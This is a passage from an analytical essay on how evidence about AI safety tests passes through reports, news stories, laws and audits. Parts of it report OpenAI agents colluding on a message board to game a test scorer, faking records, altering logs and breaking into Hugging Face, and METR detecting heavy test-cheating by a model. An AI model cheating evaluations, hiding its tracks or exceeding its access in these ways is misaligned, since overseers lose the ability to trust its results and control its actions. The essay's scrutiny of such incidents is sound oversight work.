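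OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Where the two reports agree, readers may therefore be reading the investigators' findings twice.

### How many agents attacked?

The investigators reported, as their main figures, that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched for the test. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* and Casar (2026), a letter from Representative Greg Casar to OpenAI, distinguished between the two figures, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) did not.

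| Account | Agents on the message board | Agents in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | Roughly 1,200 | About 700 |
| Greenblatt | About 1,200 | 700 |
| SC Media UK | Approximately 1,200 | 700 |
| Casar | Roughly 1,200 | Some 700 |
| Axios | "Thousands" | No separate figure |

"Thousands" would be right for the number of agents in the test, so Axios may have attached a true figure to the wrong group. Axios adds in the same sentence that the exchange of messages eventually led "them" to break into Hugging Face, which suggests that all the thousands took part. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* describes the attackers as "hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents", which is vaguer than 700 but correct.

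A third figure, which the report gives in places, is easier to misuse: over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack. Only 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58%, did so. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The main text and a footnote explain this, but the caption of one chart refers only to "agents on the message board". A reporter who applied the caption's figure to all 1,200 agents would get more than 1,080 attackers.

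The dates also changed, in a thread by Greenblatt, one of the investigators. The thread gives 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, which is eleven days shorter than the period in the report. This makes OpenAI's terms look stricter than they were, but it makes little difference to the evidence, because the investigators worked almost entirely with records from that week. Casar's letter gives the full period, presumably because it cites the report itself.

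### Whom were the agents trying to fool?

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, written before the outside investigation, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions instead of solving the tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general way to produce correct answers. But they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have handed in the answers.

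The revised account supports a different claim about the agents, though not a more favorable one. According to Wijk and colleagues, whenever agents in the cases they saw gave a reason for tampering with their transcripts, it was to fool the scorer, never people. That finding depends partly on the sympathetic analysts, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

Casar's letter says agents faked records and tried to alter logs "to avoid detection". It doesn't mention the automatic scorer, so a reader would naturally assume the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. An agent that cheats a scorer may also be willing to hide from its human overseers, but the investigators found much less evidence of hiding from overseers than of cheating the scorer.

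A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) goes further, saying that agents coordinated to evade detection and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as a decoy to protect the broader effort. It cites the part of the investigators' report on extracting information about the scorer. But according to the report's overview and Greenblatt's thread, agents sacrificed their own chances at the test so that others could learn how the scorer worked. The agents may also have talked about decoys, but these experiments were meant to gather information, not to protect the group from people looking for it.

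The same letter, citing the New York Times, says that OpenAI allowed the investigators "only data on a single week". That is nearly right about the data, though the investigators also requested and received a transcript from June. It is wrong if readers take it to mean that OpenAI had agreed to a period of only one week, because the agreed period was 18 days.

Both letters kept the caveats that supported their demands. Casar mentions that the investigators couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis and couldn't study events before 26 June or after 13 July. Neither letter mentions that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. Every caveat Casar repeats is in the report, but someone who read only his letter would have a lower opinion of OpenAI's cooperation than the investigators, who called the company "very forthcoming".

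Casar also writes that METR lists "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, but the report lists it among the topics that the investigation did not cover. The change of wording could suggest that the investigators had looked and failed to reach an answer, when the agreement had prevented them from looking.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a third letter, from Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report. This report is easy to confuse with the outside investigators' report, which OpenAI also redacted. The investigators' statement that nothing else important was missing applies only to their own report.

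Legislators can, however, seek more evidence than what first reaches them. The first congressional requests relied on the press, and the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats introduced their summary of the incident with "According to public reporting". Casar asked OpenAI for logs in August, received an answer without them, and wrote again. Hawley sent 16 questions and asked for documents. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September at which a researcher who had investigated the incident would speak. A senator at such a briefing could ask the researcher about the decoys directly, bypassing several intermediaries.

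### A caveat that survived

The most careful news story among these cases is about a measurement that METR itself did not trust. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, so the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

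eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported all three results.

| How METR counted cheating | METR's estimate | METR's 95% interval | What eWeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The estimate and the interval |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The estimate, as "highly uncertain" |
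| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | The estimate, and that it was beyond the test's reliable range |

METR wrote that it did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for Sol a robust measurement, and eWeek reported that caveat. eWeek also explained that a time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running, and warned that the test did not show Sol reliably doing 270 hours of human work. A less careful story could have quoted METR accurately and still misled readers by announcing a 270-hour model.

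eWeek left out the interval around the 71 hours. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times its lower end. "Highly uncertain" is accurate but doesn't convey how wide that range is. eWeek also left out that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information. OpenAI's power over the post matters little for the three estimates, which didn't make anyone look good. It matters more for METR's judgement that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, which eWeek did report, because METR based that judgement partly on scores OpenAI had supplied.

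The caveat may have survived because eWeek had no story without it. Nobody can report three incompatible estimates without explaining why they differ, and the headline is about that explanation. By contrast, journalists could leave out the restriction in the blackmail test and still have a complete and more exciting story. Evaluators could help caveats survive by making a result's main weakness part of how they state the result. If METR had published its usual estimate of 11.3 hours and put the other two in a footnote, most news stories would probably have printed one number.

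One well-handled story doesn't show how often caveats survive, though, and in the trial of health press releases most news stories left them out.

### Must a news story simplify?

Reporters can fairly reply that they have to condense the evidence. Nobody could print 1,300 transcripts, and even the notes on them by the investigators' AI analysts run to well over a thousand pages. A reader with five minutes learns more from an imperfect article than from a report they won't read.

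Lack of space might excuse omissions, but most of the errors here saved no space. "Thousands" is no shorter than "1,200". "GPT-4 told TaskRabbit worker it was not a robot" would have been an accurate headline, and shorter than Vice's. eWeek's article included the three estimates and takes only about three minutes to read. OpenAI has a better excuse for leaving out the researcher's hint, since its summary was brief, but one more sentence would have been enough to include it.

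Reporters can also uncover new information. Axios miscounted the agents, but it interviewed Cotra, who said the investigators didn't believe their AI analyst had deceived them, though they had no way to confirm that. She also compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. Readers can learn from the interview how confident one investigator is, which helps them judge how far to trust the analysis. The interview isn't a second source on what the agents did, because Cotra is one of the report's three authors.

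Other reporting drew on people outside the investigation. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that the incident felt like a big warning to people outside the company, but that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside it. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether there was a wider pattern. One employee's remark is much weaker evidence than a set of transcripts, but the official investigation had supplied no evidence on this question. The letter also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website.

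So an article can report one claim poorly and still help readers check another. Readers of the Axios article would do best to rely on the investigators' report for the number of agents and on Axios for Cotra's doubts about the AI analyst.

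## What evidence reaches the regulator?

Public authorities receive four kinds of evidence about AI models, and their rights to follow it up vary widely. A senator can invite a researcher to a private briefing, but a regulator who wants more evidence than a company has sent needs either a legal power to demand it or the company's consent.

| Evidence | Who writes it | What it leaves out | What the authority can demand next |
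|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The developer | Transcripts, test items, most of the reasoning | In California, New York and Illinois, no express right to the assessment behind it |
| Full confidential report | The developer | Most transcripts, and anything the developer's tests missed | In the EU, more documents and access to the model |
| Auditor's opinion | A firm the developer hires | Most of the evidence the auditor saw | In Illinois, only the redacted report |
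| The authority's own test | The authority | Abilities the test missed, and later versions of the model | In the UK, nothing by right |

### Summaries for the states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The developer can publish these summaries in a system card, so the state may start from the same public document that journalists use.

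Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could be very important, since an unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the developer decides how thorough each assessment is, which limits what the office can learn from the summary.

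The Office then has a conclusion and little of the evidence for it, as March and Simon described. Published test results often leave out evidence too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and that developers' own reports had the widest gaps.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may also remove passages from the documents it publishes. It must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law gives the Office no express right to read that text. The state's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and a court could then order the developer to produce documents, but someone would first have to suspect the violation.

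As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three state laws in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, closely follows California's law, but it requires developers to describe their safety procedures "in detail" and to get the state's agreement to depart from the three-monthly schedule. The office that receives the summaries, part of the Department of Financial Services, may be able to use the Act's rulemaking powers to ask for more.

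The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the published summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare several developers' verdicts, but it could not rescore the answers behind them, because developers only have to publish the summaries.

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make developers less likely to invent a favourable result. They exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on its model's chain of thought was wrong, but the exemption might well cover it. The ban therefore protects less against honest mistakes, which only somebody with access to the evidence is likely to catch.

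### A fuller report in Europe

The European Commission can see much more evidence. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it have to use some other method.

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model in the EU, although it can sometimes send an interim version first. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and includes its test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the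 public gets at most a summary.

For each relevant test, the developer must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let the AI Office check whether the developer's description fits the model's answers, but five samples can miss a rare problem. If a model gave dangerous help in 2% of its answers, five random samples would include no dangerous answers about 90% of the time. The code allows the AI Office to ask for more than five, and it would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

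The developer still writes the Model Report, so an ability that its tests failed to draw out won't appear there. The Commission has two ways to go further:

- Article 91 of the Act allows it to request the developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
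- Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, or to appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

The Commission could uncover selective reporting, such as the hypothetical developer announcing one "below" result after running five tests, but it would have to request the records of every test of that ability. If it requested only the records of the announced test, it would receive a complete and accurate file on that test and nothing about the other four.

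The power to demand evidence can also strengthen a summary even when the authority doesn't use it. Suppose a developer that expected no questions would report one in ten unfavourable results as "below". Its summary would have a likelihood ratio of 6.3, the same as the eager relay's report. If the prospect of having to produce the records reduced that share to one in twenty, the ratio would rise to 9.3.

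That effect depends on how much the developer fears being caught. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

### The auditor sees more than the state

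From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the first to require this. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. If it does, others may later struggle to reconstruct what the auditor relied on.

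The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly entitles either office to see the report "with redactions" if it asks.

Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The legislators evidently expected the state might sometimes obtain one, but gave it no express right to do so. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead that the public read a redacted version while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report.

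Illinois SB 315 has an independent auditor check developers, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own published framework. A developer could therefore set its danger threshold far too high and still pass the audit by following its framework.

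Suppose 90% of developers with harmless models would pass such an audit, as would 80% of developers with dangerous models. A pass would then be weak evidence that the model is harmless, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. It could be much stronger evidence that the developer followed its own procedures, which would give readers more reason to trust the test results in its system card. The AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor takes on trust, but readers also need to know which claim the auditor examined.

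A yearly audit can also go out of date before the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### When the government runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models itself, so its findings don't depend on how developers describe their own results.

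The institute has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. To test a model before release, it needs access early enough to do useful work. It may also need a version that seldom refuses, to find out what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards. Access to the model's chain of thought would help the institute's staff judge whether the model had recognised the test and held back.

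A developer can limit each of these. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. If developers submitted only the models they expected to do well, a run of favourable government reports would be weak evidence about the models they kept back.

The developer may also change the model between the institute's test and the release. Testers can report accurately on the early version they had, but a reader who applies their finding to the released model is relying on the developer's word that the two are similar enough.

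### The Medicare notification

Scheduled reports and tests are little help when something unexpected happens. The authority then depends on an incident report, which the developer can't write until it notices the incident. In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government in September.

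Reporting deadlines could shorten only the second of these delays, because they all start from what the developer knows.

| Rules | Deadline for most incidents | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
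| Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also make it harder for a developer to gain time by postponing a formal conclusion, because knowing enough of the facts starts the time limit. Australia would have learned nothing in July under any of these rules, because OpenAI didn't know about the access then. The absence of a report at that point had a likelihood ratio of one, since the government would have heard nothing whether or not the access had happened.

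These state laws do not govern notices to Australia, but they also show how narrow the definition of an incident can be. Leaving aside theft of the model itself, a reportable "critical safety incident" requires one of the following:

- harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

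If a model got into a government database and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty to report it under any of the three laws.

Even a prompt report may contain little evidence. The states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. They don't require logs or transcripts. An authority could therefore learn of an incident within three days and still know only the developer's first interpretation of it.

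### The Nimrod safety case

More signatures on a safety claim don't help if nobody who signs has examined the evidence. A detailed example is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, attributed the fire in a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

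The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to identify and assess an aircraft's hazards and show how its operators control them. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the contractor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

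BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with a recommendation for further work. The fire hazard that Haddon-Cave later blamed for the loss was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task and did not disclose how much work remained.

QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry contracted the work out and then accepted it with little review or challenge. The review criticised both the ministry and its adviser because they "did not ask some intelligent questions". The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated the fire hazard as tolerable. People at all three organisations tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because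 it had flown for more than 30 years.

The adviser's approval therefore added almost nothing, and if the ministry took it as confirmation, it was counting BAE Systems' analysis twice.

A warning also came from outside the documents when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case continued for another four months. It took nearly four years in total and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

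The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records BAE Systems' reply that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, which should have included a proper assessment of the fire hazard whether or not that hazard caused this crash.

The review depended on the ministry, one of the organisations it criticised. It had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's buildings and used some of the ministry's staff. Those ties could have softened its conclusions, so its severe verdict on the ministry is stronger evidence.

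According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave review's 84 recommendations and set up the Authority as a separate body in April 2010. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name would have made it harder to assume the aircraft was safe and then look for supporting evidence.

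The comparison with AI has limits. The ministry owned the Nimrods and had commissioned the safety case, so it could have read every page and sent an engineer to look at the pipes, but it failed to use that access. An official in Illinois may ask equally intelligent questions and have no right to the answers. On the other hand, the ministry needed the aircraft in service, while an AI regulator usually has no product of its own to keep running.

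The hazards of a language model are also harder to find than the Nimrod's. Engineers understood what happens when fuel meets a hot pipe, and could find places where the two were close together. No inspection of a language model produces a comparable list of everything it can do, so even a regulator who reads every transcript may miss an ability that the tests didn't reveal. The main changes that contributed to the Nimrod's danger came about ten years apart, in roughly 1979 and 1989, whereas developers often replace their models within months. A safety case that took four years to write would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

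## What preserves the original evidence?

The Ministry of Defence could go back to the evidence behind the Nimrod safety case, but most people who receive a safety claim can't, because nobody has kept the evidence with the claim. Two much older traditions handle second-hand reports in nearly opposite ways. American courts mostly refuse to hear such a report unless the original speaker comes to court. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, accept reports from people long dead but want the name of everyone who passed them on.

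### Speakers who are not in court

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. If a witness testifies that her neighbour said the getaway car was red, the neighbour's statement is hearsay when used to prove the car's colour, but not when used only to show that the neighbour was awake and talking.

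The committee that drafted the rules explains them in notes reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A witness may have seen, remembered or described an event badly. Courts guard against this by making witnesses take an oath, appear in person and answer the other side's questions, but the neighbour, who is at home, does none of these. The committee thought the questioning mattered most, though it called faith in its effectiveness a "belief, or perhaps hope".

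When a report has passed through several people, the same doubts arise about each of them. *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin* (Friedman, 1992) adds that a failure can also arise between two speakers. Suppose someone says "Tina is beautiful", meaning that she has an appealing spirit, and a listener later testifies that she is good-looking. Either of them could be at fault, depending on what the words ordinarily mean. In the running example, the regulator changed "the biological-weapons threshold" to "the threshold for dangerous capabilities". It may have misread the review or worded its own statement carelessly, and someone would have to ask to find out which.

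The rules have many exceptions, mostly for statements made in circumstances that encourage accuracy. Some apply even if the speaker could testify, and cover what patients tell doctors to get a diagnosis, routine business records, and many public records. Others apply only when the speaker is unavailable, and cover earlier testimony under oath, the words of someone who believes they are dying, and statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them to be true. A residual exception covers other statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness.

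A party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent uses it. Somebody suing a developer could therefore use its system card against it, while the developer would need a hearsay exception to offer the card as proof that its model was safe. The rule exists for fairness between opponents, not reliability, but there is also less reason to doubt a system card's unfavourable results, since a developer has little to gain by inventing them.

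Each part of hearsay within hearsay needs its own exception to the rule against hearsay. Minnesota has almost the same rule, and the comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay* gives the example of a hospital record that quotes a patient's complaint of pain. One exception covers the patient's statement and another covers the hospital's record of it. The headline "New AI model is safe, regulator finds" relies on four speakers. A party who offered it to prove that the model was safe would probably fail, because no standard exception covers ordinary news reporting.

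In 1961, the legal scholar Jack Weinstein proposed that courts weigh hearsay instead of excluding it, with safeguards such as advance notice to the other side and freedom for judges to comment on how much the evidence was worth. The drafting committee conceded that some hearsay is better than some live testimony, but rejected the proposal because judges would have too much discretion, rulings would be harder to predict, and civil and criminal cases would need different rules.

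Those reasons concern how to run a trial, and they don't show that hearsay is worth little. England's civil courts have weighed hearsay since the Civil Evidence Act 1995. Under the Act, they consider, among other things, whether the party offering it could reasonably have produced the original speaker, whether the report passed through several people, whether anyone had a motive to conceal something, and whether the original account was edited. A newspaper reader could ask the same questions about a safety claim.

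One advantage of exclusion is that it pushes a party to produce the source. In the earlier table, a "below" that had been through three relays had a likelihood ratio of 4.6. A court that refused to hear it would lose that evidence, but if the refusal led the party to bring in the original test result, the court would have a ratio of 18 instead. A newspaper reader can't put that pressure on a developer, so if she ignores the headline, she loses the relayed evidence without getting the original result.

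### Chains with names

A hadith has two parts, the text and the chain of people who passed it on, in which A heard it from B, who heard it from C, and so on back to the Prophet. Medieval scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of these narrators, recording when they lived, whom they had studied with, and whether they were known for honesty and a good memory. To count as sound, a hadith needs an unbroken chain of honest and precise narrators. Its text must also not contradict better-attested reports, and neither the text nor the chain may have a hidden defect. Lower grades include "good", "weak" and "fabricated".

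Most hadith critics treated a chain with a missing name as weak, however reliable the other narrators were. They also looked for disguised gaps, because some narrators were known for saying that a report came "from" a famous teacher when they had heard it from somebody in between. Critics accepted these narrators' reports only if they said explicitly that they had heard the teacher themselves. The regulator's phrase "external review found" similarly leaves unclear whether there was an intermediary.

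Parallel chains can raise a report's grade. Scholars treat a report as certain if so many people transmitted it at every stage that they could not plausibly have colluded. A second chain can also raise a weak report to "good" if the weakness was something like a narrator's poor memory, but not if the narrator was a suspected liar. This distinction is sensible because two narrators will seldom misremember a report in the same way, but they may share a motive for telling the same lie.

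The historian Joseph Schacht criticized the method in 1950. He argued that chains tended to grow backwards, because people who already held a legal doctrine attributed it to earlier and more respected authorities, so an impeccable chain could be a sign of later editing. He also noted that many apparently separate chains run through one narrator, whom he suspected of having put the report into circulation. If he was right, the parallel chains have a common source and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Others, notably Harald Motzki, have compared how the wording varies between branches and concluded that some reports are considerably older than Schacht thought.

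Critics graded a narrator's accuracy partly by comparing his reports with other people's, but if everybody had drawn on the same earlier source, their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy. Later scholars also had to take the biographical dictionaries on trust.

A newspaper could name the whole chain in one sentence, such as "according to the regulator, which cited an outside review, which cited the developer's own test". This would show readers that there was only one test and whom to ask about it, though it wouldn't make the claim any more probable. Because the earlier links in a safety claim are documents, a reader who can find them can check them without having to judge anyone's memory. Medieval hadith scholars had to judge the people in the chain because its earlier links were mostly conversations.

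### A verdict, a ratio or the data?

Each intermediary could pass on a likelihood ratio instead of only a verdict, so that readers could multiply their own prior odds by it. Many forensic scientists recommend that experts report their findings this way. Lund and Iyer argue that Bayes' rule doesn't support combining one person's prior odds with another person's ratio, because the ratio reflects the expert's own choices as well as the evidence.

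Suppose a machine tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. One observer assumes the tosses are fair and puts the chance of heads next at 0.5. Another thinks the coin may be biased and says 0.6. A third suspects that each toss tends to resemble the last and says 0.325. All three have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. But anyone who passes on only the 0.325, without the tosses, has mixed a guess about the machine into the evidence, and the next person can't separate the two.

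Lund and Iyer would rather have experts report how their method performs on cases where the right answer is known. In their example, an expert concludes that glass on a suspect's clothes came from a broken window. A recipient who knows only that the expert is more likely to say this when it is true gives the statement a likelihood ratio of 2. If the expert also shows that she reached this conclusion in 95% of test cases where it was true and 5% where it was false, the ratio rises towards 19 as the number of test cases grows. On the same assumptions, it would be about 10 after 20 cases of each kind and 16 after 100.

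Test cases in which the glass came from elsewhere are more useful than those in which it came from the window. A hundred of them would raise the ratio to about 9, while a hundred cases with glass from the window would, on their own, leave it at exactly 2, because the recipient still wouldn't know how often the expert is wrong about glass from elsewhere. For a safety test, the equivalent of glass from elsewhere is a dangerous model, so a developer that shows only how reliably its test passes harmless models has told readers almost nothing. It could do better by training a model to hide some harmless ability and checking whether the test finds it.

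Such results need to be specific. Lund and Iyer warn that recipients learn nothing definite about how often a method goes wrong from hearing it called "validated" or from a list of an expert's years of experience.

Their critics have replied in different ways. Gittelson and colleagues agree that recipients need their own ratio and say that nobody had argued otherwise. Aitken and Nordgaard defend adopting the expert's ratio, arguing that under certain conditions the recipient reaches the same conclusion as a single person with both sets of information would. Lund and Iyer answer that those conditions include accepting all the expert's assumptions. Doing so may be tolerable when the expert is a neutral laboratory, but it is harder to accept when a developer is assessing its own product.

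Sending the two probabilities separately is a compromise between sending only their ratio and sending the full data. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (Bergstra, 2018) analyses this option, which Lund and Iyer had raised. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a ratio of 18, and so do 0.018 and 0.001. Someone who sees the result directly can treat the two pairs alike. But after one relay that errs one time in twenty in either direction, the first pair gives a ratio of 9.1 and the second only 1.3, because the relay's false reports of such a rare result outnumber the true ones. A reader needs both probabilities, not just the ratio, to allow for the relay's errors.

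Bergstra also suggests that an expert should send the probabilities before saying what the evidence turned out to be. His reason is technical, but the same order would be a useful safeguard for AI tests, because a developer that publishes its error rates before running the test can't choose them to suit the result.

Few newspaper readers could use a thousand scored answers, so the verdict has to stay. But the two probabilities and the counts behind them should accompany it for the few people who will use them.

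### Records that others can check

Transcripts and logs protect readers against a summary that is accurate but incomplete, like OpenAI's account of the TaskRabbit run. But a developer that picks which transcripts to release can mislead readers as easily as with a summary, so it should release all of them or let someone else choose a random sample.

The hearsay rules define a declarant as a person, so courts generally don't treat a record that software produced automatically, such as a log, as hearsay. They still need to know that the record is genuine. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* quotes two rules that let a qualified person certify this in writing. One covers records from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result", and the other covers copied data authenticated by "a process of digital identification".

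The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If a developer publishes the hash of its transcripts on the day of the test, anybody who receives the transcripts later can recalculate the hash and confirm that they haven't been altered since.

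A published hash removes Locke's reason for distrusting a copy of a copy. The holder of the twentieth copy can check it against the hash without trusting any of the 19 people who handled it before. A digital signature also proves who issued the file, so nobody could pass off a forged review as the reviewer's.

But a hash can only show whether the exact text has changed. The reviewer in the example paraphrased the system card, and a paraphrase's hash won't match the original's even if the paraphrase is faithful. A link to the original passage is more useful here because readers can compare the two sentences. It should go directly to the passage in a saved copy, since few people will search a 200-page system card and web pages change. Most readers still won't follow the link, but one who does can publish a correction if the paraphrase is wrong.

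### Decisions made before the result

A developer that announces its danger threshold before testing can't raise it after seeing the score. A hash of its gpt-oss thresholds would have let OpenAI keep them secret from METR at first and prove later that it hadn't changed them.

A hash alone doesn't protect a short secret. If the threshold is a score out of 1,000, an outsider can hash every possible score in a moment and see which one matches. The developer therefore has to add a long random string to the threshold before hashing it, and reveal the string when it reveals the threshold.

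The same advance commitment can cover the list of tests, the number of attempts and the rule for combining the results. This guards against a developer running five tests and announcing only one. It can't reveal a test that the developer ran privately and never listed, or ensure that a threshold is sensible.

Marked redactions show readers that text is missing, and a stated reason gives them something to dispute. An outside reviewer with the full text can then say whether the hidden part matters, as METR has done for Anthropic. Readers can't check a redacted file against an ordinary hash of the original, because removing even one word changes the hash. A developer that expects to redact can instead hash each passage separately, again with random strings, and publish the list of hashes, so that readers can check every passage they are allowed to see.

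Expiry conditions stop a true finding about an old model from passing as a finding about a new one. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail, and they suggest checking more often on things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's governance at intervals, review a model again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for details that can change from day to day.

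Copies of a finding stay online after it has lapsed, so the version and date need to be in the sentence that journalists are likely to quote, for example "the version we tested in March scored below our threshold". If they appear only in an appendix, the first person to relay the finding will leave them out.

### Standard forms for reporting tests

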